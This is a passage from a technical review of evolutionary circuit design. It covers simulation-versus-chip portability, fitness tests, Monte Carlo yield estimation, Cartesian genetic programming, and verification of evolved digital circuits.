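| Simulation only | about 20 | Of two top circuits from a final generation, one worked on the chip and the other did not |
| Chip only | about 20 | The example circuit worked on the chip but not in simulation |
| Combined | 5 | The six best final circuits responded similarly in both tests |
| Complementary, P = 0.5 | 5 | The six best final circuits responded similarly in both tests |

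The circuit with the higher fitness in simulation failed on the chip, so building only that circuit would have missed the one that worked. The fitness function rewarded a high voltage for a logical 1, so the search had improved the simulated output without improving the real output.

The ten mixed runs agree with the theory, but they are too few to show how reliable it is. A method that failed in 45% of runs would still have a 5% chance of five successes in five runs. Even if the two mixed methods are counted as one, a method that failed in about 26% of runs would have the same 5% chance of ten successes in ten runs. Checking six circuits from one run adds less information than checking one circuit from each of six runs, because members of a final population are usually close relatives.

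The larger gap is that Stoica and colleagues do not report how many of the roughly 40 pure runs produced a portable circuit, and only illustrate the pure methods' failures with selected circuits. If 80% of the pure runs did produce one, there would be an 11% chance of all ten mixed runs succeeding even if mixing had no effect. Stoica and colleagues also judge agreement by the similarity of the responses, without a numerical threshold.

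Stoica and colleagues also expect mixtrinsic circuits to be more portable to other chips, but this experiment did not test that. A search on one chip and one model samples only two versions of the hardware, one of them simulated, and may keep the temperature and supply voltage the same for both. After a mixtrinsic search, an engineer can vary the temperature and voltage in the simulator and have some reason to believe the result, which is an advantage over a purely intrinsic search.

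### Better tests for circuits meant for manufacture

Mixtrinsic evolution in its original form requires both a reconfigurable chip and a good model of it, which few groups in the 1990s had. Groups that evolved analog circuits in simulation often had no suitable device to test them on, and manufacturers often did not release the models of their commercial devices. JPL had both a chip and a model because it designed its own array.

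Nobody can fabricate every candidate for a circuit that will be manufactured as a fixed chip. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) describes testing candidates on a mix of models instead. Some candidates can run on a fast, simplified transistor model and others on the manufacturer's full model, or on models of different fabrication processes. Horrocks had earlier averaged fitness over simulated process variations, and roboticists use a similar idea when they randomize their simulators.

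Most of the 2004 techniques concern the fitness test. Human designers assume that a logic gate should drive other gates and work at any speed up to some limit. Several of the group's earlier circuits lacked these properties because the fitness tests had not measured them.

The order of the inputs matters when testing an OR gate. Its output should be low when both inputs are low and high for the other three combinations. The original test went through the four combinations once, so the output rose once and never fell. When the group later tested falling outputs, the gate was very slow. A complete test must include three transitions that raise the output and three that lower it, and the input sequence 00, 10, 00, 01, 00, 11, 00 covers all six.

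The timescale of the test can also lead a search to poor circuits. One evolved NAND gate, whose output should be low only when both inputs are high, worked when its inputs changed over microseconds but gave wrong outputs when they changed over seconds. Circuits of this kind rely on stored charge and work only if the inputs switch before the charge drains away. Testing only at slow speeds, however, produces slow gates. To avoid both problems, the group simulated a long period in steps short enough to show how fast the gate switches.

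A realistic load for a gate is another gate of the same kind. In an earlier AND gate, the inputs fed the current-carrying terminals of the transistors. The gate worked when driving a fixed capacitor, but its output voltage deteriorated when it drove a copy of itself. Loading each candidate with its own copy tests both whether it can drive such a gate and whether it is easy to drive. Because this takes longer to simulate, the group allowed inputs to connect only to the transistors' control terminals, which draw very little current. This restriction made gates that could be chained together evolve almost ten times faster.

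### The NAND/NOR gate in simulation and in silicon

The group applied several of these techniques to a gate that acts as either NAND or NOR, whose output is high only when both inputs are low. The supply voltage, 1.8 or 3.3 volts, determines which. According to Stoica and colleagues, no conventional design switched functions in this way. The evolved circuit has six transistors and is more compact than separate NAND and NOR gates with a multiplexer to choose between them.

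Most of the group's experiments at this stage used 40 individuals and 400 generations. Candidates started with three or four transistors and could grow to 30. For the NAND/NOR gate, the search tested candidates only in simulation, using a single simplified transistor model at the nominal temperature and supply voltages. It tested the transitions that change the gate's output, restricted the input connections and simulated each candidate for 1.5 seconds.

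Fabrication tested the design in a way that the search had not. *Silicon Validation of Evolution-Designed Circuits* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2003) was the first report of circuits evolved in simulation and then made in silicon, using a 0.5 µm version of CMOS, a standard chip manufacturing process. The 2004 paper compares the fabricated NAND/NOR gate with its simulation and reports the results of other checks.

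| Check | Where it took place |
|---|---|
| Correct output for transitions between inputs | In simulation during evolution, and again on the fabricated chip |
| Correct output over long periods | In simulation during evolution |
| Driving an identical gate | In simulation after evolution |
| The manufacturer's full transistor model | In simulation after evolution |
| Operation at 1 MHz with a small load | After evolution; not stated to be on silicon |
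| Operation at −20 and 200 °C | After evolution; not stated to be on silicon |
| Supply voltage 10% above and below nominal | After evolution; not stated to be on silicon |

The silicon measurements agreed very well with the simulations for all the input sequences. This is better evidence of portability than the AND gate provides, because the circuit worked in a physical form that the search had never tested. But Stoica and colleagues do not say how many fabricated chips they measured, so readers can infer little from the result about differences between chips.

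The temperature and voltage results need more caution because their place in the paper suggests that they came from simulation. If they did, the result at 200 °C depends on the transistor model being accurate at that temperature. The supply voltage result is still notable because the gate changes function with voltage. If the 10% tolerance applies to both settings, the gate must keep one function from 1.62 to 1.98 volts and the other from 2.97 to 3.63 volts, and switch somewhere in between.

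The circuit passed these checks even though the search had never varied temperature or supply voltage. Most, but not all, of the other circuits from the same programme that were evolved with partial testing worked across the full ranges. Stoica and colleagues found it convenient to evolve these simple gates at nominal conditions and check them afterwards. They caution that this may not always be the fastest way, and that their simplified transistor model would not be accurate enough for designs at very high frequencies.

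## Simulating manufacturing variation during the search

The search for the NAND/NOR gate included changes in temperature and supply voltage only in a final check, but a simulator can include them in the fitness test. It can also vary the transistors, so that each candidate runs on a sample of simulated chips and its fitness depends on all of them. Simulated chips take only computing time, and the search can use a new sample in every generation.

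Stoica and colleagues credit Horrocks, who published with Khalifa in 1996, with the first use of this idea. His fitness measure was an average:

F(g) = (1/N) Σ f(g, ξⱼ), summed over N sets of process parameters

Here ξⱼ is one set of process parameters, such as the transistors' threshold voltages, and f is genotype g's score with them. A circuit that works only with the nominal parameters scores well in one term of the sum and badly in the others. As with tests on several real chips, a circuit with a high mean score can still fail in rare cases.

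### Corners and random draws

Engineers often represent variation by a short list of extreme cases called corners. CMOS circuits contain two complementary kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, and a process corner specifies whether each kind is slow, typical or fast. Adding a supply voltage and a temperature gives a process, voltage and temperature (PVT) corner. *GLOVA* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses five process corners, two voltages (0.8 and 0.9 V) and three temperatures (−40, 27 and 80 °C), which makes 30 combinations.

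A process corner shifts all transistors of one kind together, as if the whole chip had come out slow or fast. But neighbouring transistors on one chip also differ from each other, and many analog circuits rely on matched pairs. A simulation that uses only corners doesn't include mismatch within these pairs.

Monte Carlo simulation fills this gap by drawing the transistor parameters at random. GLOVA draws them in two steps:

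chip: h₁ ~ N(0, Σ_global)

transistors on that chip: h₂ ~ N(h₁, Σ_local(g))

The first line draws a shift for the whole chip, and the second adds local deviations around it. The local variances depend on the design because large transistors vary less than small ones. Under the usual rule, the standard deviation of the threshold voltage is proportional to 1/√(width × length), so a transistor with four times the area varies half as much. A search that can change transistor sizes can therefore reduce the variation as well as find circuits that tolerate it.

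### Yield and spread

A manufacturer cares more about yield, the share of manufactured circuits that meet the specification, than about the average score. *Simulation-Efficient Analog Circuit Yield Optimization via Monte Carlo Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimation* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates yield as the fraction of random draws in which the circuit meets every limit.

Suppose the specification allows a gate a delay of at most 110 picoseconds (ps), and delays follow a normal distribution. Circuit A has a mean delay of 100 ps and a standard deviation of 5 ps. The limit is two standard deviations above the mean, so the yield is about 97.7%. Circuit B has a lower mean delay, 98 ps, but a standard deviation of 10 ps. The limit is only 1.2 standard deviations above its mean, so the yield is about 88.5%. A search that minimized mean delay would select B and lose about nine more circuits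 per hundred.

Subtracting k standard deviations from the mean, as with scores from several real chips, can correct this. Let the margin be 110 ps minus the delay, so that larger values are better:

S = mean margin − k × standard deviation

Circuit A scores 10 − 5k and circuit B scores 12 − 10k, so A scores higher when k is above 0.4. Each k also corresponds to a target yield. A score of zero means the limit lies exactly k standard deviations from the mean, which gives a yield of 97.7% for k = 2 and 99.87% for k = 3.

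These conversions assume a normal distribution. If the distribution could have any shape, a score of zero with k = 2 would guarantee a yield of only 80%. An engineer who uses this score during the search should therefore count the failures of the final circuit directly.

That count takes many simulations. With 100 draws, the estimate of A's yield has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is usually precise enough to rank A above B but not to distinguish 97.7% from 99%. According to *Breaking the Tuning Barrier* (2026), a relative error of 3% requires more than 1,000 draws per corner, or over 25,000 SPICE runs to check one circuit at 25 corners.

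A small circuit also needs a much higher yield if a chip contains many copies of it. If 100 copies of gate A vary independently and all must meet the limit, only about 10% of chips will work.

### Evolving logic cells that vary less

Digital chips contain many copies of the same few gates, which engineers take from a library of standard cells. Hilder (2010), in *Evolving Variability Tolerant Logic*, describes a system built at the University of York to improve such libraries. The system addresses atomic-scale variation caused by the random placement of dopant atoms and the rough edges of transistor features. Hilder expected this variation to become a major problem in transistors smaller than 50 nanometres.

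The York group worked with transistor modellers at the University of Glasgow. Their transistor models came from three-dimensional atomic-scale simulations, and they adapted the results for SPICE so that each simulated copy of a gate could have different transistors. Hilder, Walker and Tyrrell (2009), in *Optimising variability tolerant standard cell libraries*, then used a genetic algorithm to choose the transistor widths in each gate. A wider transistor carries more current and varies less, but it takes more power to switch and slows the gate that drives it.

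Because speed and power conflict, the fitness test had several objectives. A multi-objective algorithm can keep every design that no other design beats on all objectives, so the engineer can choose the compromise. Hilder's early experiments ran in two stages, first with uniform transistors and then with variable ones. He later used a computing cluster to study the optimized gates in more statistical detail.

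The method reduced the statistical spread of delay and power consumption in two-input gates. Hilder also studied larger circuits and found less variable delay in an evolved multiplier. These results all come from simulation, so they depend on the transistor models being accurate.

Changing transistor widths does not change a gate's wiring. Walker, Hilder and Tyrrell (2009), in *Towards evolving industry-feasible intrinsic variability tolerant CMOS designs*, evolved the wiring as well, then analysed how the resulting designs responded to variation. Hilder, Walker and Tyrrell (2009), in *Designing variability tolerant logic using evolutionary algorithms*, combined the two approaches, with a library of evolved and optimized gates at the lower level and larger evolved blocks at the higher level.

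Engineers can also reduce spread without designing new cells. *Standard cell library tuning for variability tolerant designs* (2014) describes a method that selects the less sensitive cells from an existing library. On a widely used microprocessor design, the method cut the spread in timing by 37% and increased the area by 7%. Evolved cells should be compared with this much simpler method, ideally on the same processor.

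### Making transistor-level tests faster

Monte Carlo tests multiply the running time of a search that is already slow. Lawson (2015), in *Hierarchical Strategies for Fault-Tolerance in Reconfigurable Architectures*, notes that SPICE often takes minutes to simulate one circuit, and that measuring the circuit's variability may require hundreds of samples. A search with 40 candidates per generation and 400 generations, the size that Stoica and colleagues typically used, tests 16,000 candidates. At 100 draws per candidate and one minute per draw, the search would take about three years on one processor.

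The York group spread its simulations over many computers. *Acceleration of Transistor-Level Evolution using Xilinx Zynq Platform*, by Mrazek and Vasicek at Brno University of Technology, replaced SPICE with a much simpler simulator. Their device combines an ordinary processor, which runs the evolutionary algorithm, with an FPGA, which simulates the candidates.

The simulator represents each signal by one of seven values instead of a continuous voltage: 0, 1, a weakened 0, a weakened 1, a disconnected state, a short circuit and an unknown state. It needs the weakened values because an n-type transistor passes a low voltage well but loses some of a high one. Mrazek and Vasicek used SPICE to work out how a transistor responds to each combination of inputs and stored the results in a table.

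For each combination of inputs to the circuit, a correct output scores 5 points, a correct but weakened output scores 2, and a wrong output scores 0. One four-transistor XOR gate, whose output should be high when its two inputs differ, gives a weakened output for two of its four input combinations. It therefore scores 14 out of 20, so the search can still favor a better gate.

This set-up ran about ten times faster than an optimized software version and evolved circuits with up to five inputs. Mrazek and Vasicek report that an earlier simulator with a cruder transistor model tended to produce circuits that did not work, so the additional signal values are useful.

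The fast simulator is less useful for robustness because its fitness test does not measure delay. The test therefore cannot be used to distinguish a fast gate from a slow one or to estimate how much delays would vary between chips. A search could still use the fast simulator to find working arrangements of transistors, then switch to SPICE with random draws to choose the transistor sizes.

### Sizing an analog circuit with GLOVA

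Much of the recent work on variation concerns analog sizing, in which an engineer sets the wiring and a program searches for the transistor dimensions and other component values. These programs often use methods other than evolution, but they must also score each candidate on many imaginary chips without simulating all of them every time.

GLOVA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its actions by trial and error. An action here is a new set of component sizes. The search begins with designs that meet the specification under typical conditions, which it finds by Bayesian optimization, a method that fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next design. GLOVA simulates these designs at all 30 corners and stores their worst scores. Each later iteration has five steps:

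1. A neural network called the actor proposes new sizes, starting from the previous design.
2. GLOVA selects the corner with the worst recent score and draws three random sets of transistor deviations there.
3. It simulates the design with all three and keeps the worst score. A design that meets every limit scores 0.2, while the others receive a negative score that reflects the size of their shortfalls.
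4. If the results leave enough margin, GLOVA repeats the small test at the other corners. A design that passes everywhere goes on to full verification, which stops at the first failure.
5. If the design fails, its worst score becomes training data for a set of neural networks called the critic, which predicts how well a design will do in bad conditions. The actor then learns to propose designs that the critic rates highly.

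The critic takes the mean of its networks' predictions and subtracts three times their standard deviation. This standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree about a design, not how widely the design's delay varies. GLOVA therefore avoids designs for which it has little information, as well as designs predicted to fail.

The margin test in step 4 uses the spread between simulations. Each performance figure must still meet its limit after GLOVA moves the mean four standard deviations in the unfavourable direction. The multiplier is so high because three draws give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If performance follows a normal distribution, a design whose true mean is two standard deviations inside the limit will pass at one corner about 23% of the time, and one with six standard deviations of margin will pass about 89% of the time. The test rejects some excellent designs,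 but it avoids thousands of simulations of poor ones.

GLOVA starts full verification with the cases most likely to fail. It uses the earlier draws to estimate which transistor deviations hurt performance, then sorts the remaining draws accordingly.

Kim and colleagues tested GLOVA on three circuits in a 28-nanometre process. The hardest was a memory-chip amplifier that senses whether a cell holds a 0 or a 1, together with its supporting transistors. The search had to choose 12 dimensions, with about 10²⁴ possible combinations. The amplifier had to produce at least 85 millivolts for either stored value and use no more than 30 femtojoules per bit. Designs that improve the signal for one value tend to worsen it for the other.

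The comparison included two earlier reinforcement-learning methods. RobustAnalog treats each corner as a separate task and simulates only the most important ones. PVTSizing adds Bayesian optimization to find better starting designs. The table gives the number of simulations each method used on the memory circuit, followed by the share of runs that succeeded.

| Verification required | Simulations to verify one design | GLOVA | PVTSizing | RobustAnalog |
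|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corners | 30 | 390 (100%) | 2,066 (100%) | 6,406 (100%) |
| 30 corners, 100 local draws at each | 3,000 | 6,916 (100%) | 300,332 (100%) | 557,050 (83%) |
| 6 voltage and temperature settings, 1,000 global and local draws at each | 6,000 | 72,853 (100%) | 224,768 (87%) | 753,048 (53%) |

The simulation counts cover only successful runs, so the table understates how many simulations the less reliable methods need. Kim and colleagues do not give the number of runs behind each percentage, so it is hard to judge how far to trust the 100% figures.

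In the bottom row, GLOVA needed 129 iterations of three draws each, which account for fewer than 400 of its 72,853 simulations. It used nearly all its simulations to check designs, so the order of the checks matters. When Kim and colleagues removed the sorting, the number of simulations rose to 765,375 and the success rate fell to 95%.

A successful run means that one design passed every simulation, which does not guarantee perfect yield. If a design fails in 1% of draws at one corner and never elsewhere, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 draws there. With 1,000 draws, a design that fails in 0.1% has the same chance. GLOVA also stops at the first design that passes, so the more borderline designs it checks, the more likely it is to accept one by luck. Testing accepted designs on fresh draws would show how often this happens.

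### Other ways to spend the simulations

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PPAAS*, use reinforcement learning to train one program to size a circuit for a range of specifications across process, voltage and temperature (PVT) corners, so that the same training serves many tasks. They report about 4.1 times better simulation efficiency than existing methods. This approach is most useful for a company that reuses a circuit with different requirements.

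Tan and colleagues instead try to get more information from each simulation. An estimated yield counts only passes and failures, so a small improvement in the design often leaves it unchanged. Their method uses the amount by which a circuit passes or fails, which does change, to decide which way to adjust the design. It makes two versions of a design, with small changes in opposite directions, and simulates both with the same random transistor deviations, so any difference in score comes from the design changes. Each adjustment uses four such pairs, or eight simulations.

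They compared the method with five others on five simple amplifiers, with a target yield of 95%. On a three-stage amplifier, the method needed 200 simulations to reach the target and Bayesian optimization needed 1,600. RobustAnalog and the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES both missed it even with 3,200. On a two-stage amplifier, however, the method and CMA-ES did equally well, needing 100 simulations each.

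Evolutionary searches can use shared draws by testing all candidates in a generation on the same simulated chips. The search should change those chips between generations, or it may fit the circuit to that particular sample. The margin score is harder to adapt to evolutionary search. When Tan and colleagues used it in CMA-ES instead of a yield estimated from ten draws, the final yields were lower on all five circuits.

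A third approach, *AnalogScout* (Long and Zhu, 2026), uses a language model to edit the circuit description and set goals for parts of it, while conventional software calculates the component sizes and checks the result at nine PVT corners. With 16,000 simulations per search, it produced amplifiers that used 43.3% less power than those from CMA-ES.

Its results also show why corners cannot replace random draws. One of its best designs met every specification at all nine corners during the search, but in a later Monte Carlo test with 500 draws of transistor mismatch, only 91.4% of the simulated circuits passed, short of the 95% target. The test used typical process conditions, so the failures came from differences between transistors, which the corners had left out.

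### When the transistor model is wrong

All of these yields are predictions from simulated transistors, so errors in the model can make them wrong. Suppose the model of circuit A omits some wiring capacitance that adds 5 ps to every delay. The true mean is then 105 ps, and the true yield is 84.1% instead of 97.7%. More Monte Carlo draws would not correct this, because they reduce only the sampling error. Ten thousand draws would still give a yield near 97.7%, with a standard error of only 0.15 percentage points.

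The spread can also be wrong. If A's true standard deviation is 8 ps instead of 5, its yield is 89.4%, barely better than B's. Correlations between parameters also matter. Tan and colleagues first assumed that all the process parameters vary independently, then that related ones tend to vary together. With each amplifier's starting design unchanged, the yield fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for one amplifier and rose from 64.1% to 75.0% for another. A wrong guess about these correlations could therefore make the yield estimate too high or too low, depending on the circuit.

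A search makes model errors more dangerous because it tends to select candidates whose performance the model overestimates, just as a search on five chips favours circuits that happen to suit those five. Stoica and colleagues observed that evolved designs do not normally work outside the model and conditions they evolved under. If the model omits an effect, no simulated corner or random draw includes it, so selection cannot act on it.

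Repeating the measurements with the same transistor model can reveal gaps in the fitness test. Long and Zhu used independent scripts to check 156 designs from several methods, and 46 failed. Of these, 40 missed only a safety margin that the search had checked under typical conditions but not at the other corners. An error in the transistor model would presumably have gone undetected, because it would have affected both the search and the check.

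Testing a design with a second model offers some protection against errors in the first, provided that the two do not share the same faults. Stoica and colleagues tested their NAND/NOR gate with a model of another manufacturing process, and it worked there too. When the distribution of process parameters is uncertain, Tan and colleagues suggest a more systematic approach, which is to search for designs that do well under a range of plausible distributions. This still covers only the kinds of error that someone has thought to include. To deal with the others, an engineer has to measure manufactured circuits and update the model, or use hardware that can be corrected after manufacture, such as the PAnDA chip that Bale, Campos and colleagues describe in *An Evolutionary Approach to Runtime Variability Mapping and Mitigation*.

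## Restricting evolution to digital building blocks

Errors in a transistor model matter much less when a circuit depends on its transistors only for correct logic. Engineers achieve this with the digital abstraction, and an evolutionary search can do the same by building every candidate from logic gates connected according to digital design rules. Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, calls this constrained evolution and notes that it gives the same result in a simulator as on a chip.

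### How logic gates hide the physics

A logic gate is physically an amplifier with a high gain. When its input is clearly low or clearly high, its output is close to one of the supply voltages, and small changes in the input barely affect the output. One common standard for 3.3-volt chips requires a gate to output at least 2.4 volts for a one and at most 0.4 volts for a zero. The next gate must read anything above 2.0 volts as a one and anything below 0.8 volts as a zero. Noise or a weak transistor can therefore shift a signal by up to 0.4 volts, called the noise margin, without changing its meaning.

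Each gate also restores the signal. A logic one that arrives at 2.1 volts leaves at 2.4 volts or more, so disturbances do not add up from gate to gate. In a chain of 100 analog amplifiers with a gain of one, a shift of 10 millivolts per stage could add up to a full volt.

A gate's output is meaningful only after it has settled. If two inputs change at slightly different times, the gate can briefly give a false output. In a clocked circuit, flip-flops prevent these false outputs from doing harm. A flip-flop is a memory element that copies its input at each tick of the clock and holds it until the next. The clock period T has to satisfy

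T ≥ t_ff + t_logic + t_setup

where t_ff is the time a flip-flop takes to output a new value, t_logic is the longest delay through the gates, and t_setup is how long the result must hold still before the next tick. Heat, low voltage and process variation all change these delays, but the circuit computes exactly the same function as long as the inequality holds. Sekanina built an evolvable circuit that could run at 77.4 MHz, which is a period of 12.9 nanoseconds. He ran it at 50 MHz, or 20 nanoseconds, so every delay could have grown by 55% without causing an error. In Thompson's tone discriminator, by contrast, any change in the delays moved the frequencies at which the output switched.

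Banning feedback loops gives similar protection without a clock. If every connection leads forwards, each gate settles once the gates feeding it have settled. The final output then depends only on the present inputs, and temperature affects only how long it takes to appear. Gordon and Bentley describe how researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, used this rule. Their chip would fail after about 10,000 reprogrammings, enough for only 200 generations of 50 candidates, so they tested candidates in a logic simulator. They banned feedback so that the final circuit would behave the same on the chip apart from its delay.

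This protection can fail in several ways. If the clock is too fast for the slowest path, flip-flops store values that have not settled, and the resulting errors vary with the chip and the temperature. A path can also be so fast that a new value reaches a flip-flop before the flip-flop has finished storing the old one. Loops without a clock make the circuit depend on timing again, even if every component is a logic gate. This happened in the tone discriminator, which ran on an ordinary digital FPGA. Finally, the manufacturer guarantees voltages and delays only within a rated range of temperature and supply voltage. For many commercial FPGAs, the temperature range is 0 to 85 °C.

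### Encoding circuits as lists of integers

Cartesian genetic programming, which Julian Miller and Peter Thomson introduced, builds the ban on feedback into the genotype. It arranges gates in u columns and v rows, and each gate can take its inputs only from the circuit's inputs or from gates in earlier columns. Two integers identify the sources of a gate's inputs, and a third identifies its function. Each circuit output needs one more integer to identify the gate that supplies it. A circuit with nₒ outputs therefore needs 3uv + nₒ integers.

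A full adder, to take a small example, adds two bits, A and B, to a carry bit, C, and outputs a sum bit and a new carry. Let A, B and C be sources 0, 1 and 2, let the gates be 3 to 7, and let the function codes be 1 for AND, 2 for OR and 3 for XOR. The genotype has 17 integers.

| Gate | Integers | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1, 3 | A XOR B |
| 4 | 3, 2, 3 | gate 3 XOR C, which is the sum |
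| 5 | 0, 1, 1 | A AND B |
| 6 | 3, 2, 1 | gate 3 AND C |
| 7 | 5, 6, 2 | gate 5 OR gate 6, which is the new carry |
| Outputs | 4, 7 | sum and carry |

Fitness is the number of correct output bits over all possible inputs. The adder has eight input combinations and two outputs, so a perfect score is 16.

Suppose a mutation changes the first integer of gate 6 from 3 to 0. The gate now computes A AND C. The sum is still correct, but the carry is wrong when A is 0 and both B and C are 1, so the score falls to 15. Since the mutant is also a loop-free logic circuit, it makes this error on every chip, at every rated temperature and in any correct logic simulator. Evolution can still produce wrong circuits with this encoding, but testing a circuit once, in one condition, is enough to find an error that would occur in all of them.

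Some mutations leave the score unchanged. Changing gate 7 from OR to XOR, for example, has no effect on its own because gates 5 and 6 never both output 1. But the mutation to gate 6 causes two errors instead of one if gate 7 has already become XOR. Such neutral changes can therefore affect what later mutations do, and they seem to help the search. Gordon and Bentley report that three-bit multipliers became harder to evolve when Vassilev and Miller forbade neutral changes.

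Sekanina used a simple search with five candidates per generation, in which the best candidate survived and the others were its mutants. Once a candidate got every output bit right, the fitness also rewarded small circuits:

F = nₒ × 2ⁿ + uv − g

Here n is the number of inputs and g is the number of gates in use. Spare gates in the array made the search much more successful. For a circuit that multiplies a four-bit number by a three-bit number, 6 of 100 runs succeeded with 56 gates available and 59 of 100 with 70. The smallest correct circuit also shrank, from 45 gates to 41. In these runs, a gate could connect to any earlier column. When Sekanina limited connections to the column immediately before it, no run succeeded with either array.

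### A reconfigurable array inside an FPGA

A virtual reconfigurable circuit implements such an array in hardware, on top of an ordinary FPGA. The FPGA's own configuration stays fixed during the search, and evolution changes only a register that controls the array. Sekanina's version for small logic circuits has six inputs, six outputs and 80 logic elements in eight columns of ten. It tests a candidate in five steps:

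1. A genetic unit on the same FPGA copies a parent's 880 bits, flips some of them and writes the result into the configuration register. It writes one column of 110 bits per clock tick, so this takes eight ticks.
2. The register controls multiplexers, which are switches that pass on one of several signals. Each element has 11 configuration bits. Four bits select each of its two inputs from up to 16 sources, and three select one of eight functions.
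3. The elements compute their outputs, and flip-flops store them at each tick. A new test input can enter at every tick while earlier ones move through later columns.
4. A fitness unit goes through all 64 input combinations, compares the outputs with a stored truth table and adds one point for each correct bit. The maximum is 384.
5. If the candidate beats its parent, the genetic unit replaces the parent. Otherwise it discards the candidate.

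The array offers a strong guarantee of portability. Design software can check the timing of every path through the multiplexers and elements before evolution starts. No bits that the search then writes into the register can create a loop, connect two outputs together or make a path longer than those the software checked. Sekanina also described the array in a standard hardware language, so an engineer can build it on a different FPGA.

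The array takes up a lot of space. It uses 2,141 lookup tables (the small memories in which an FPGA stores logic functions), or about 27 per element. An FPGA can implement a two-input gate in one lookup table and a full adder in two. In the array, the adder needs at least five elements, or about 134 lookup tables, mostly because of the multiplexers.

The multiplexers also add delay. At 50 MHz, a signal takes 160 nanoseconds to pass through all eight columns. Sekanina expected that optimizing parts of the system could raise its maximum speed from 77.4 MHz to more than 120 MHz. A finished product can avoid this overhead, because an engineer can read out the best configuration and compile it as an ordinary fixed circuit.

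Each candidate takes 72 clock ticks (eight to configure and 64 to test), or 1.44 microseconds at 50 MHz. The system evolved a correct three-bit multiplier in all 100 runs, taking an average of about five million generations of four candidates each. Sekanina gives the average time as 14.3 seconds, but this assumes a 100 MHz clock, which is faster than the design could run. At 50 MHz, the average would be 28.7 seconds.

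The FPGA, running at 50 MHz, took about 5.8 seconds for a million generations, while a program on a 2.6 GHz Pentium 4 took 18 seconds. Sekanina himself considered the speedup unimpressive. Logic is quick to simulate in software because an ordinary processor can handle 32 test inputs at once. The hardware is more useful for a small device that has to run evolution without a separate computer.

### Reconfiguring the FPGA itself

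Evolution can also change the FPGA's own configuration, which makes the extra multiplexers unnecessary but slows each change. Whitley and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per configuration. At that rate, loading the 20 million candidates in an average multiplier run would take 2.2 years.

Partial reconfiguration is faster because it rewrites only part of the chip, and the rest keeps running. The FPGA family Sekanina used had an internal port for this, but he judged it too slow. Each of his tests took about a microsecond, so he wanted each change to take only tens of nanoseconds.

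This delay matters less when each candidate takes longer to test. If partial reconfiguration took 100 microseconds, each candidate for the multiplier would take about 70 times as long as in the virtual array. But Sekanina also evolved image filters, which took 1.29 milliseconds each to test, so the same delay would add only 8%. Partial reconfiguration would probably be the better choice for the filters, since it would also free the space that the multiplexers occupy.

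Direct access to the configuration also makes it easier to break the digital design rules. If evolution can change any wire, it can create the kind of unclocked loop that Thompson's circuit relied on. One way to prevent this is to fix the wiring in a loop-free pattern and let evolution change only the contents of the lookup tables.

### Building with larger blocks

Sekanina puts the practical limit of gate-level evolution at about 100 gates. Larger circuits need longer genotypes, in which most mutations have little effect or are harmful. To address this, the Tsukuba group proposed function-level evolution, which uses larger units such as adders as its basic elements.

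In Sekanina's image filters, each block takes two 8-bit pixel values and performs one of eight operations, including addition, averaging, and choosing the larger or smaller value. A filter calculates each new pixel from the old pixel and its eight neighbours. The search favours filters whose output differs least from a clean original image. The resulting circuits were equivalent to 1,000 to 5,000 gates, or 10 to 50 times the gate-level limit. According to Sekanina, nobody had evolved a useful filter of this kind from individual gates.

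The table compares the two systems, which Sekanina built on the same model of FPGA. The times assume a 50 MHz clock.

| | Logic circuits | Image filters |
|---|---|---|
| Array | 80 elements, 1 bit wide | 40 blocks, 8 bits wide |
| Lookup tables in the whole system | 5,522 (19% of the chip) | 12,324 (43%) |
| Time per candidate | 1.44 microseconds | 1.29 milliseconds |
| Example of a search | 28.7 seconds for a three-bit multiplier | 51.6 seconds for 10,000 generations |

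Sekanina's experiments with median circuits, which output the middle value of a set of inputs, allow a more direct comparison. With AND and OR gates, 2 of 200 runs succeeded for 11 inputs and none of 200 for 13. With blocks that compare two values and swap them if they are out of order, evolution produced correct circuits with up to 25 inputs. The two searches also differed in population size and other settings, but the gap is large. A sequence of compare-and-swap blocks cannot lose or duplicate a value, so the search avoids a huge number of useless circuits.

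Gordon and Bentley describe two objections to larger blocks. First, the designer has to choose blocks that suit the problem, and evolution can find only designs that those blocks can express. Second, Thompson argued that large blocks can make a circuit harder to improve gradually. If every mutation replaces a whole adder, a small change to the genotype can cause a large change in fitness, and in the extreme case the search is no better than random guessing. The filters and median circuits show that the method works when the designer already knows which operations are useful. For unfamiliar problems, Kaufmann (2013), in *Adapting Hardware Systems by Means of Multi-Objective Evolution*, investigated a compromise in which the search collects subcircuits from its own candidates and reuses them as blocks.

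### Errors on untested inputs

A digital circuit that behaves identically on every chip can still be wrong. Suppose the fitness test for the full adder leaves out the case in which A is 0 and both B and C are 1. A circuit that computes the carry as A AND (B OR C) gets all 14 output bits right in the other seven cases and needs four gates in total, one fewer than the correct adder. A search that rewards small circuits will therefore score the wrong circuit higher.

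The same problem prevented Miller and Thomson from evolving correct multipliers using only part of the truth table. They had more success with square-root circuits, where the missing cases affected only the least significant bits. Image filters that Sekanina evolved on a 128 × 128-pixel image worked well on other images, but filters evolved on smaller images worked well only on the image used for training.

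Exhaustive testing solves the problem for small circuits, but each additional input doubles the number of tests. At 50 million tests per second, testing a circuit with 6 inputs takes 1.3 microseconds. Testing a multiplier for two 16-bit numbers, which has 32 inputs, takes 86 seconds, which is too long for a search with millions of candidates. Testing a multiplier for two 32-bit numbers would take more than 11,000 years.

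Some building blocks greatly reduce the number of tests needed to verify a circuit for every input. If a network of compare-and-swap blocks correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones, then it sorts any numbers, by a theorem called the zero–one principle. A network that sorts seven 8-bit numbers has 2⁵⁶ possible inputs, but 128 tests are enough to prove it correct.

Formal equivalence checking is a more general remedy. The checking software feeds the same inputs to the candidate and to a reference circuit that engineers trust. It adds an XOR gate to compare each pair of outputs and an OR gate to combine the results, so the combined circuit outputs 1 whenever the two circuits disagree. A SAT solver then either finds an input that makes the output 1 or proves that none exists, which shows that the candidate is correct for every input without testing each one. For the four-gate adder, the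 solver would find the missing case.

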